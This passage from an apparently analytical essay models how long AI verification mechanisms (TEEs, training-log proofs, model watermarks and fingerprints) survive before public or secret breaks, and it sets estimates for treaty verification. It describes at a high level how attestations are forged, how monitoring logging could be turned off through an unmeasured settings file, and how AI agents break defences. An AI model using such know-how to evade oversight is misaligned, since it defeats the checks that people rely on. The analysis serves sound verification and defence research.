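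We count grade-four breaks, in which the verifier accepts false evidence. A TEE counts as broken once someone has publicly forged an accepted attestation or taken the secret needed to forge one. This rule shortens SEV-SNP's survival time from 45 months to eight. A watermark or fingerprint counts as broken once someone has removed or hidden it.

When we know only a range of dates, we use its midpoint. We leave out schemes with no known start date. We also leave out patched versions, because we could date only one of them. The table gives times in months, and for unbroken schemes we count the time up to December 2026.

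| Family | Broken after | Still unbroken after |
|---|---|---|
| TEEs | SEV-SNP 8, Ice Lake SGX 16, SEV-ES 27, Nvidia H100 28, SEV 29, TDX 33, original SGX 34 | Nitro Enclaves 74 |
| Training logs | Proof-of-learning 5 | Three proposals from 2026, 6 each; Chang and colleagues' scheme 18; Proof-of-Training-Data 42 |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | FPEdit 1, EditMF 1, RoFL 4, Implicit Fingerprints 6, Perinucleus 7, greedy residuals 11, MergePrint 11, Adi 12, Zhang (marked) 12, Chain & Hash 14, ProFLingo 15, Instructional Fingerprinting 20, DAWN 26, Blackmarks 28, Zhang (noisy) 38, Zhang (unrelated) 38, DeepSigns 40, DeepMarks 40, Uchida 50 | TrFP 2, SIF 6, Construction-Driven Injection 6, domain-specific watermark 19 |

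That makes 27 breaks and ten censored observations. The domain-specific watermark is in the right-hand column because attackers only partly defeated it.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Kaplan and Meier published the standard method for data like these in 1958. It uses each unbroken scheme for as long as we have watched it and then drops it from the count. At every month in which a break occurs, let *n* be the number of schemes still under observation and unbroken, and *d* the number that break. The estimated chance of surviving to month *t* is the product

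S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

over all the break times up to *t*.

Two of the 37 schemes break in month 1, so S = 1 − 2/37, or about 95 per cent. TrFP then leaves the count because it is only two months old. One of the remaining 34 schemes breaks in month 4, so we multiply by 33/34 and get 92 per cent. The rest of the calculation goes the same way.

| Month | Still at risk (n) | Breaks (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
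|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 2 | 0.946 | 95% |
| 4 | 34 | 1 | 0.971 | 92% |
| 5 | 33 | 1 | 0.970 | 89% |
| 6 | 32 | 1 | 0.969 | 86% |
| 7 | 26 | 1 | 0.962 | 83% |
| 8 | 25 | 1 | 0.960 | 80% |
| 11 | 24 | 2 | 0.917 | 73% |
| 12 | 22 | 2 | 0.909 | 66% |
| 14 | 20 | 1 | 0.950 | 63% |
| 15 | 19 | 1 | 0.947 | 60% |
| 16 | 18 | 1 | 0.944 | 56% |
| 20 | 15 | 1 | 0.933 | 53% |
| 26 | 14 | 1 | 0.929 | 49% |
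| 27 | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 45% |
| 28 | 12 | 2 | 0.833 | 38% |
| 29 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 34% |
| 33 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 30% |
| 34 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 26% |
| 38 | 7 | 2 | 0.714 | 19% |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 0.600 | 11% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 6% |

The curve drops below one half at month 26, so the estimated median survival time is 26 months. If we had left out the ten unbroken schemes, the median would have been 16 months, which is too short because it counts only schemes that were broken.

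Estimated survival at two years is 53 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 70 per cent. The later part of the curve is much less reliable. The final drop, from 11 to 6 per cent, comes from one break when only two schemes were left.

The method also makes assumptions that these cases don't meet. According to StatPearls' *Survival Analysis*, a medical reference article, whether a case is censored should be unrelated to whether the event would have happened, and cases that join late should have the same prospects as those that joined early. Several of our schemes are unbroken because nobody has attacked them, and the newest watermarks faced attackers who could draw on years of earlier work.

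### A constant hazard

A simpler model assumes that the hazard λ is the same at every age. Then

S(t) = exp(−λt), with λ = breaks ÷ total time at risk.

The 37 schemes were at risk for a total of 739 months, so λ = 27/739, or about 3.7 per cent a month. The average survival time is 1/λ, or 27 months. The median is shorter, at 19 months, because under a constant hazard a minority of schemes last a very long time and raise the average.

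Break rates differ a lot between families. TEEs had seven breaks in 249 months (2.8 per cent a month), watermarks and fingerprints had 19 in 407 (4.7 per cent), and training logs had one in 83 (1.2 per cent). The training-log rate is close to meaningless because a second break would nearly double it.

The constant-hazard model fits the pooled data fairly well. It gives a scheme a 65 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 27 per cent chance of surviving three, compared with 66 and 26 per cent on the Kaplan–Meier curve. At two years its estimate is too low, at 42 per cent compared with 53.

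The mismatch arises because the hazard in this pool rises with age. It was 2.7 per cent a month during the first two years and 6.3 per cent after that. We doubt that verification schemes get weaker as they age. One project broke seven of the older watermarks in August 2021, when they happened to be between two and four years old. A list of mostly failures will also tend to show a rising hazard, because nearly everything on it has to break before the list ends.

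### Why the hazard of NIST's candidates fell

NIST's 69 candidates, a complete list, don't have this problem. Their hazard fell steeply.

Attackers broke 21 of the 69 schemes in about 13 months. If the breaks came halfway through the period on average, the total time at risk is 48 × 13 + 21 × 6.5 = 760.5 months, and the hazard is 21/760.5, or 2.8 per cent a month. The true figure is probably a little higher, since several attacks came in the first days. Attackers broke 12 of the remaining 48 over the next 57 months. The same calculation gives a hazard of 12/2,394, or 0.5 per cent a month.

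A constant hazard for the whole period would be about 1 per cent a month. At that rate, we would expect only nine breaks in the first 13 months, but there were 21.

One explanation for the falling hazard is that the weak schemes were broken first. Suppose 100 schemes consist of 50 weak ones, each with a hazard of 10 per cent a month, and 50 strong ones, each with a hazard of 0.5 per cent a month. The average hazard starts at 5.25 per cent. After a year, about 15 weak schemes and 47 strong ones remain, and the average has fallen to 2.8 per cent. After two years it is 1.4 per cent, even though no individual scheme has become stronger.

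The other explanation is that cryptanalysts rushed to attack the candidates in the first year, then returned to other work or concentrated on fewer schemes. In that case, the survivors may be no better than the schemes that were broken, and their hazard could rise again as soon as someone studies them.

We can partly separate these explanations by splitting the 48 survivors. The 28 schemes that NIST kept had a hazard of 0.76 per cent a month, compared with 0.18 per cent for the 20 it dropped. We would expect this gap if attention matters, though as we saw earlier it may also be due to speed or luck. But the schemes NIST kept were candidates for a worldwide standard, and each probably got at least as much attention as in the first year. Their hazard still fell by almost three quarters. We therefore think the early loss of weak schemes explains more of the fall, at least for the schemes that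 stayed in the competition.

Cryptographers also disagree about how far to trust designs that have survived attack. *Too Much Crypto* argues that decades of attacks on established designs such as AES and SHA-3 have brought diminishing returns, so designers could cut the number of rounds (repetitions of the scrambling step) without losing security. The paper also quotes an opposing view from Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2009 that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as you can break.

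### A curve that flattens with age

We can extend the example of flimsy and solid schemes by giving every scheme its own hazard, drawn from a gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of curves with two settings, a shape *a* and a rate *b*. Averaging exp(−λt) over all the possible hazards gives

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · [bᵃ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = (b / (b + t))ᵃ,

where the integral runs over all positive λ and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call the result a Lomax or Pareto type II distribution. Lun and Khattree (2021) credit Harris with using this kind of mixture in 1968.

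The hazard at age *t* is a/(b + t), which falls as the scheme gets older. If a scheme has already gone *u* months without a break, its chance of lasting another *t* months is

((b + u) / (b + u + t))ᵃ.

To match the NIST record, the curve has to pass through 48/69 at month 13 and 36/69 at month 70, which requires a ≈ 0.184 and b ≈ 2.1 months. A shape parameter a this far below one means most schemes have a very low hazard while a few have an extremely high one. Because we fitted two parameters to two data points, the exact match was guaranteed and is not evidence that the model is right.

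| Time already survived | Chance of lasting one more year | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 54% |
| 1 year | 89% | 74% |
| 2 years | 93% | 80% |
| 5 years | 97% | 88% |

The first year without a break improves the forecast most, raising a scheme's chance of lasting another five years by 20 percentage points. The second year adds only six or seven. Under a constant hazard of 1 per cent a month, a new scheme would have almost the same chance of lasting five years, 53 per cent, but its chance of lasting another five would stay the same however long it survived.

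These numbers describe schemes that experts were attacking in a public competition, so a device that spends its first year in a locked laboratory should stay on the first row. The gamma model also cannot fit our pool of verification schemes, because the model's hazard always falls with age and the hazard for those schemes rose.

### When a system has no breaks at all

We may want to estimate one system's hazard from its own history. The usual estimate of the average time between failures is total test time divided by the number of failures, as *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data* describes for defence testing. This estimate is undefined if the system has not failed.

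An old remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S events in T trials. But the answer depends on what we call a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, and 11/21 if each year does.

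They fix this by treating time as continuous and starting with a distribution for the hazard that is the same whether we measure in days or decades. Updating it on S events in a period T gives a gamma distribution, so the survival formula has the same form as before. With no events, they recommend

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T).

The formula gives Nitro Enclaves, which has gone 74 months without a known forgery, a 76 per cent chance of lasting two more years. If another year passes without a break, its chance of lasting a further two years rises to 78 per cent. TrFP is only two months old, so its chance of lasting another year is 14 per cent. If it lasted that year, its chance of surviving the year after would be 54 per cent.

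The 14 per cent figure is too low to be credible. It is low because the scheme is new, not because the scheme has shown any weakness. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs poorly when the observation period is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait.

*Survival Times and Probabilities*, a short derivation of much the same result, shows how to include such reasons. Prior knowledge enters the formula as if it were *w* extra months already survived, and the chance of lasting another *x* months after *y* months becomes

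(w + y) / (w + y + x).

If we set *w* to 27 months, the average survival time in our pool assuming a constant hazard, TrFP's chance of lasting another year rises from 14 to 71 per cent. The higher estimate is based almost entirely on other schemes, so its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble TrFP.

### Whether every scheme breaks in the end

A scheme may be unbroken because it is secure or because attackers have not yet found its flaw. Bernstein and the cryptographer Daniel Brown disagreed about how a model should treat these two possibilities.

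Bernstein writes p(M) for the probability that someone publicly breaks a scheme within M months, and lets the eventual probability, p(∞), be less than one. Some schemes may never break. If a scheme has survived M months, the chance that it will still break at some point is

(p(∞) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M)).

By November 2023, after 70 months, the share of NIST's candidates that had been broken, p, was 48 per cent. If p eventually reaches 60 per cent, 23 per cent of the schemes that were unbroken in November 2023 will fail.

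*Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (Brown, 2021) models how much safer data becomes when it is encrypted with several unrelated methods at once. The model assumes that every scheme would break eventually, so p(∞) = 1. Each scheme has its own constant hazard, which Brown estimates from how much public thought has already gone into attacking it.

Bernstein objects that nobody could prove this model wrong. A break agrees with the model, and if a scheme survives, a defender of the model can say that attackers haven't spent enough time on it yet. Since every scheme has its own hazard, one scheme's history also gives no basis for predicting another's.

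Brown replied that the assumption was a precaution, and that whether anyone will find an attack matters more than whether one exists. A scheme might be certain to break eventually but have only a one-in-a-million chance of breaking within 100,000 months, and the eventual break would help only an attacker who could foresee it.

We think Brown is right that, for a treaty lasting 13 years, the probability that a scheme is eventually broken hardly matters. Bernstein's objection is more important, because a verifier needs estimates that evidence could prove wrong. We can answer it by assuming, as the gamma model does, that the hazards of similar schemes come from a common distribution, so that the record of some schemes can be used to make predictions about others.

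In the same exchange, Brown pointed out a flaw in the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The curve falls only when something breaks, so it stays flat after the last break in the data. For NIST's candidates, it would stay at 52 per cent for ever, as if the 36 survivors were completely safe. It is flat only because there are no later data, so it is not a forecast.

For those 36 schemes between November 2023 and December 2026, extending the flat Kaplan–Meier curve predicts no breaks, the gamma model about three, and a constant hazard of 0.5 per cent a month about six. Someone could test these predictions by repeating Bernstein's count, though one discovery that broke several related schemes could make any of the models look wrong.

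Brown's model measures time by how much thought people have put into attacking a scheme, so a more powerful attacker gets through more of it in the same number of months. This measure is attractive for verification because calendar time can be very misleading, as it was for the watermarks that survived only until someone ran the right tests.

Suppose independent experts have attacked a sealed sensor for 1,000 hours without success. The formula for a system with no breaks, with hours in place of months, gives the sensor a 1,000/5,000, or 20 per cent, chance of surviving another 4,000 hours of attack. A state could put in those 4,000 hours within a few months. If the sensor had been on sale for three years and we counted calendar months instead, the same formula would give it a 90 per cent chance of lasting another four months.

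Hardly anyone records the hours spent trying to break a scheme, and a specialist may do in an hour what would take a newcomer weeks. The best available substitute is probably the number of independent teams known to have made a serious attempt.

AI is also changing how much attack work can be done in a month. Google used its Gemini models in the review of TDX, and *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* discusses a new key-recovery attack on HAWK, one of the nine signature schemes that NIST moved forward in May. If AI systems do more of the searching for attacks, monthly hazard rates measured between 2015 and 2025 will be too low for the years ahead.

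### Biases in the pooled record

**Counting unattacked schemes as survivors** makes survival times look longer. Of the ten unbroken schemes in our pool, we know that outsiders have seriously attacked only one in public, the domain-specific watermark. Dropping the other nine leaves 27 breaks in 573 months and raises the hazard from 3.7 to 4.7 per cent a month.

**Choosing famous failures as cases** makes survival times look shorter than they are. We found most of the watermarks through papers that broke them, so we have surely missed others that are still unbroken. Halving the estimated hazard would take another 739 months in total without a break, equivalent to about 20 missed schemes that had each lasted three years. That many could easily exist, judging by the number of untested defences against adversarial examples.

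These two biases are hard to correct together. The schemes we missed are mostly ones that nobody has attacked, so adding them would reduce the second bias but worsen the first. A better pool would include only schemes that had faced at least one competent outside attack, successful or not. We can't assemble that pool from the public record, because attackers seldom publish their failures.

Secret breaks make survival times look longer than they were. If each of the seven TEE breaks had happened privately seven months before publication, as Foreshadow did, the TEE hazard would rise from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent a month. This adjustment still leaves out attacks that nobody published. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, forged a digital certificate using an attack on the hash function MD5 that was new to academic researchers. The attack became public only because somebody found the malware.

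**Treating related schemes as independent** mainly makes the estimate look more certain than it is, but it can also bias the estimate in either direction. In the NIST record it exaggerates the hazard, because the 12 later breaks came from only seven attacks. If we count schemes broken by the same attack as one design, seven of 43 designs failed, and the hazard drops from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent a month. This probably overcorrects, because we haven't merged the unbroken schemes, many of which are also related.

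The merging also weakens one of Bernstein's conclusions. Bernstein rejected the hypothesis that a scheme that survives a round of public review is at least 90 per cent likely to be secure, because with a 10 per cent failure rate, 12 or more of 48 independent schemes would fail only about once in 450 tries. After the merging, there are seven failures among 43 schemes. Seven or more would fail about 13 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out the hypothesis.

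**Disputed cases** make little difference to the estimated hazard. We left only one case in the pool unsettled, the partly defeated domain-specific watermark. Counting it as broken after four months raises the hazard from 3.7 to 3.9 per cent a month.

### The same record, counted by attack

Because related breaks are common, we recalculated the curve with each attack project counted once. The 27 breaks came from ten projects. One project broke nine of the recent watermarks and fingerprints, and another broke seven of the older watermarks. The same voltage attack broke SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail broke both TDX and Nvidia's check. We gave each project the median survival time of the schemes it broke and left the ten unbroken schemes unchanged.

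| Chance of surviving | Every scheme counted | Constant hazard, every scheme | Each attack project counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 66% | 65% | 73% |
| 2 years | 53% | 42% | 58% |
| 3 years | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| 5 years | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The median rises only from 26 to 29 months, and the hazard falls from 3.7 to 2.6 per cent a month. The uncertainty grows much more: the 95 per cent confidence interval at two years widens from 35 to 70 per cent to about 32 to 84 per cent. The five-year figure of 19 per cent depends entirely on Proof-of-Training-Data and Nitro Enclaves, the two schemes still unbroken after month 38, and neither has faced much public attack.

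## Setting a survival estimate for a new AI verification mechanism

The survival curve pools watermarks, training logs and cloud processors, and a new verification mechanism may have little in common with any of them. We therefore have to decide which part of the record applies, based mostly on what a cheater would have to defeat. That could be a cryptographic proof, a secret held in the prover's hardware, or a statistical pattern in how neural networks behave.

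### Choosing the comparison class

NIST's candidates provide the closest record for a cryptographic proof. Their hazard was 2.8 per cent a month during the first 13 months of public attack and 0.5 per cent a month after that. A new proof system should get the higher figure until cryptographers have attacked it for about a year, however long ago its designers published it. Bernstein's count excludes software mistakes, so the estimate should include an extra allowance for errors in the program that checks the proofs.

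If the mechanism depends on a secret in hardware that the prover holds, the TEE rate of 2.8 per cent a month applies. That rate covers stolen keys and forged attestations, but an operator can sometimes cheat with a genuine attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that the hardware measures a program when it starts, and anything left out of the measurement may still affect what the program does. For example, if a monitoring program reads a settings file that the hardware never measures, the operator could use the file to turn off logging, and the attestation would still be valid. Gloria Z thinks gaps like this may be the most likely way for such systems to fail, and our TEE rate excludes them.

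Other mechanisms rely on statistical patterns, such as models remembering recent training data better than older data, or chips drawing current differently for different kinds of work. These patterns are real, but no one has proved that a cheat cannot imitate them. The relevant precedents are proof-of-learning, watermarks and adversarial-example defences, which have a poor record. A power meter belongs in this class if the verifier uses it to tell training from other work, even though it is hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work by its power use would be difficult against a state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier could briefly see the prover's code.

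A few proposals fit none of these classes. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The connection could carry the text of a model's answers, but not the much larger volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. There is no key to steal, so a cheater would have to add a hidden cable or find a way to train with less communication. Inspectors can look for the cable, but better training methods could make the limit useless without anyone breaking it. We have no break rate to predict when that might happen.

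Many designs combine two classes of mechanism. Suppose one part has the TEE hazard of 2.8 per cent a month and the other has the watermark and fingerprint hazard of 4.7 per cent. If a cheater needs to defeat only one part, the hazards add up to 7.5 per cent a month, and the combination has a 41 per cent chance of lasting a year. If a cheater must defeat both parts, and the breaks are independent, that chance rises to 88 per cent.

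A program that checks training logs inside a trusted execution environment on the prover's premises gets a lower survival estimate, because the prover can defeat it by either spoofing the log or forging the attestation. Shavit's version of proof-of-learning gets a higher estimate, because a prover who invents checkpoints has to defeat both parts of the scheme.

### Reasons to expect a shorter life

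Most of the attackers in the record were university teams with small budgets. Gloria Z notes that the designers of confidential computing had in mind a dishonest company that wants to cut corners. Under a treaty, the opponent would be a state that wants to train models in secret. It might have had access to the data centre before the verifier arrived, and might have influence over the chip makers.

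A state could also pay for many teams at once. The teams would duplicate much of each other's work, as the two groups that independently found Foreshadow did, so the hazard should rise by a smaller factor than the budget. Ten teams might find a break ten times as fast as one team only if they always worked on different ideas.

Physical possession of the chips makes key theft much easier, but the TEE break rate already reflects this, since four of the seven TEE breaks in our pool relied on physical access. Raising that rate because the prover has the chips counts the same problem twice. The adjustment may be fair for a mechanism in another class.

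Baker and colleagues say that many of the verification technologies in their review have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect people to be able to get around both the on-chip and the off-chip kinds until research makes substantial progress. The open problems they list include the spoofing of partial re-execution, the weakness that defeated proof-of-learning. A design that exists only on paper has no wiring or software to attack yet, so its survival time should be counted afresh from its first working version.

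### AI as attacker and defender

AI probably shortens survival times, though it is hard to say by how much. The most direct evidence comes from AutoAdvExBench, in which Carlini and colleagues give an AI agent the paper and code for an image defence and ask it to write an attack. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21 per cent of the real defences. By July, an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent, and Carlini and colleagues broke 37 per cent with an ensemble of agents. We know of no published scores for this year's much stronger models, so we treat 37 per cent as a minimum for what they can break.

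The same ensemble broke 87 per cent of a set of exercises, which are published defences rewritten to be simple and easy to analyse. Messy code therefore seems to have protected many of the real defences. A treaty mechanism would probably have less of this protection, because both sides would want short, clean code they could read.

AI agents can also invent better attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

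The number of published flaws in ordinary software has roughly doubled in a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another count gave 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the current volume to people using AI to search for flaws.

The number of flaws that attackers use has grown more slowly:

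- Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites Cisco's security researchers, who found that published flaws rose 105 per cent from a year earlier. Additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37 per cent.
- Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. By our calculation, that is 67 per cent more per month.
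- Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, cites a VulnCheck researcher who thought in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them exploit flaws.

If verification mechanisms follow the same pattern, AI might multiply their hazard by between 1.4 (from Cisco's count of exploited flaws) and 2 (from the counts of published flaws). We lean towards 2 because criminals can choose among thousands of flaws and ignore most of them, while a treaty cheat needs one that works on a particular device and would try hard to keep its use off any public list.

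The increase may be temporary, since Cisco's researchers expect it to level off once AI has worked through old code. The designers of a new mechanism can run the same kind of search before they release it. They would mainly be looking for logic bugs, in which a program runs without crashing but breaks a rule it was meant to follow. For example, a developer might be able to start a training counter twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best, which should help small design teams.

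### Reasons to expect a longer life

Designers of treaty hardware can plan for the physical attacks that Intel and AMD treat as out of scope. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second processor with access to all the data going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe the chip's signing key, and it could also be set to disable the chip permanently. Because the memory would be inside, an attacker would have to get through the enclosure undetected before attaching an interposer like the one in TEE.fail.

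It also helps if the verifier owns the hardware, because the verifier can then choose the supplier, keep spares and take a device away for examination without asking the prover. The device would still be in the prover's building, so it would need seals and cameras. The prover would worry that it was being used for spying, but each side could put its own device on the same cable and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's processor.

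A purpose-built device also has the advantage of needing narrower security guarantees. A TEE has to protect almost any program a customer might write, while a network tap may only need to copy traffic and compute hashes. The Infineon security chips, which also had a narrow job, went 14 years before anyone found their flaw.

*AutoDojo* (2026) gives some support for restricting what a system can do. It examined defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Five defences had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but four failed when the attacks were tailored to them. The exception was Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, so it doesn't have to recognise a malicious instruction.

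Small programs are also easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that they meet a specification. Formal verification used to take experts years, but AI has made it much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Because the proofs cover the compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

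According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

A verifier needs more than this, because a program can exit normally after approving a forged log. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will be deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the Foreshadow attack supports their claim because it exploited behaviour that Intel's formal model of SGX had apparently left out.

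We would lower the hazard only a little for a proof that software cannot crash, because hardly any of the 27 breaks in our pool came from a memory error in software. We would lower it more for a proof that a network tap always records the right hash, though that proof would still hold only if nobody had tampered with the tap's voltage.

### Whether the record applies to new designs

Researchers disagree about how much the failures of existing products tell us about hardware designed for treaties. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, but they are more hopeful about new hardware. They think engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

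Petrie and colleagues want flexHEGs to resist tampering even by states and are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security. A goal is weak evidence of security, since Intel's goal in 2015 was for SGX attestation to withstand a skilled hardware attacker. We would start a first-generation flexHEG at the TEE rate, then lower the rate if outside teams tried to defeat the enclosure and failed. Baker and colleagues recommend such testing and mention a NIST contest as one way to organise it.

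Gloria Z argues that having many known vulnerabilities does not necessarily mean an approach is broken. Complex systems always have bugs, and closed designs slow down the people looking for them. We agree, and give more weight to the time before the first forged attestation than to the number of vulnerabilities. That time hardly changed between SGX and TDX, which suggests that Intel's second design was not much harder to defeat, although attackers had more experience by then.

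Some proponents of verification think that comparisons with the attack record set the standard too high. An academic can fail 50 times and publish the attempt that works, whereas a state that wants to cheat without anyone knowing may have to succeed every time. Cryptographers call this opponent a covert adversary. It has no reason to cheat if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance that the verifier detects the violation, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. Even weak checks can make p large. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of catching a violation, 60 independent checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

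This is a good reason to use a lower hazard where the likely attacks are unreliable or leave traces, but it is much less reassuring about attestation keys. Once a cheat has stolen a key, every forged statement passes, so 60 checks are no better than one. The cheat can also practise on identical equipment at home until the attack works reliably. If a check does catch something, the cheat can blame a faulty sensor, and the verifier may hesitate to accuse another government on that evidence.

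Deterrence also works only if undetected violations are too small to matter. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. The check on undeclared work would therefore have to be very precise.

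### A worked estimate

Suppose a team publishes a new way to check training logs, which relies on a statistical difference between real logs and forged ones. Nobody outside the team has attacked it. The schemes in our pool had a hazard of 2.7 per cent a month during their first two years. At that rate, the new check's chance of lasting 12 months is

S(12) = exp(−0.027 × 12) ≈ 72 per cent.

We can adjust this by multiplying the hazard. The multipliers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

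| Multiplier | Hazard per month | Chance of lasting 12 months | Chance of lasting 36 months | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.9% | 90% | 72% | 77 months |
| One | 2.7% | 72% | 38% | 26 months |
| Four | 10.8% | 27% | 2% | 6 months |

The watermark and proof-of-learning intervals can help us choose a hazard rate. If the hazard is constant and the median survival is M months, the monthly hazard is ln 2/M, or about 0.69/M. The watermarks and fingerprints published in 2024 and 2025 had a median survival of seven months, which implies a hazard of 9.9 per cent a month, 3.7 times our starting rate.

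That figure is too high because it leaves out the schemes that are still unbroken. When we add the four unbroken watermarks and fingerprints in our pool, we get nine breaks in 112 months, or 8 per cent a month, which is three times the starting rate. But attackers have seriously tested only one of those four, so 8 per cent is probably too low.

Proof-of-learning lasted five months, close to the six-month median in the bottom row. If we instead date its break to the designers' own spoofs, at 17 months, the multiplier is about 1.5. One case is not enough to settle the matter either way.

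The watermarks from 2017 to 2019 lasted a median of about three years, which suggests a much longer life and implies a multiplier of about 0.7. But they lasted that long mainly because nobody had seriously attacked them, which would not be true of a mechanism used to police a treaty.

We would use a multiplier of four for this check and tell a negotiator that it has roughly a one in four chance of lasting a year. A multiplier of three would also be defensible and gives a 38 per cent chance. Doubling the hazard again to account for attackers' use of AI tools would reduce the chance to about 7 per cent. We would not do this, because the evidence for doubling comes from ordinary software and the check's designers could use the same tools to find its flaws first.

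For hardware in the prover's possession, we would leave the multiplier at one, since the hazard rate for TEEs is almost the same as our starting rate. For a cryptographic proof system that has survived about a year of public attack, we would use one third. NIST's surviving candidates had a lower hazard rate than this implies, but the higher figure leaves some room for software mistakes.

A verifier who can't decide between the three multipliers can give them equal weight, which puts the mechanism's chance of lasting a year at 63 per cent. If it survives a year of serious attack, the highest multiplier becomes less likely, and the chance of lasting another year rises to 74 per cent. If nobody attacked it during that year, the estimate should stay at 63 per cent.

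### Breaks that nobody announces

These estimates are for public breaks. Someone else may have found the same attack years earlier and kept it secret, so the date of a public break is only an upper bound on when the scheme could first have been broken.

The discoverers of Foreshadow were about seven months ahead of the public. Suppose that a cheat always has the same lead. The chance that a publicly unbroken mechanism is already broken in secret is then

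1 − exp(−7λ),

where λ is the monthly hazard of a public break. This is 17 per cent at our starting rate and 53 per cent at four times that rate. The chance of getting through the first 12 months without even a secret break falls from 72 to 60 per cent at the starting rate, and from 27 to 13 per cent at four times that rate.

The seven-month lead is a guess based on one well-documented case. For the flaw in AMD's Milan chips, a state could have had a lead of more than four years. Some secret breaks will also never become public, and no fixed lead accounts for those. We therefore ask anyone giving a survival estimate to show how it changes under several different leads.

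### Adding the time to repair

A verifier also needs to know how long a mechanism will stay broken. If the average time to a break is 1/λ and a repair takes R months, the mechanism is broken for a share of the time equal to

R / (1/λ + R).

This assumes that each repaired version has the same hazard as the one before. The table uses three repair times. The 66-month figure is the low end of the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip mechanisms.

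| Multiplier | Firmware update, 3 months | Replaceable device, 6 months | New chips, 66 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3% | 5% | 37% |
| One | 7% | 14% | 64% |
| Four | 24% | 39% | 88% |

If the verifier learns about each break immediately, a weak mechanism with a quick repair does better by this measure than a strong one that needs new chips. The weak mechanism is broken 24 per cent of the time and the strong one 37 per cent. If the cheat knows about each break seven months before the verifier does, the weak mechanism is unsafe 65 per cent of the time and the strong one 41 per cent. A fast repair therefore cannot make up for a high hazard unless the verifier can detect secret breaks early. Changing the keys or secret inputs on a fixed schedule would help against some secret breaks.

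Petrie and colleagues propose that the second processor in a flexHEG stop the chip from working unless the processor's firmware is updated at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would prevent the long delays that left many SGX machines unpatched, but hardware flaws that firmware can't fix would remain.

Even three months may be too long. Google's researchers told Greig that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws those patches fix. A cheat could therefore learn from an update how to attack every machine that hasn't installed it yet. Gloria Z says that verifiers should treat older versions as insecure immediately, which would mean rejecting attestations from machines running those versions until the prover installed the update.

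### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. **What counts as a break?** For a treaty, it should be the verifier accepting false evidence. If the estimate excludes physical attacks, ask for a second figure that includes them.
2. **When does the clock start?** An estimate that starts at publication may include years in which there was no device to attack.
3. **Does the comparison class match what a cheat must defeat?** A sensor that encrypts its readings may still rely on a statistical pattern to interpret them.
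4. **Where did the cases come from?** Check whether the list consists mainly of famous failures or of schemes that nobody has tested.
5. **How many separate attacks are there?** Ask how many research projects the breaks came from.
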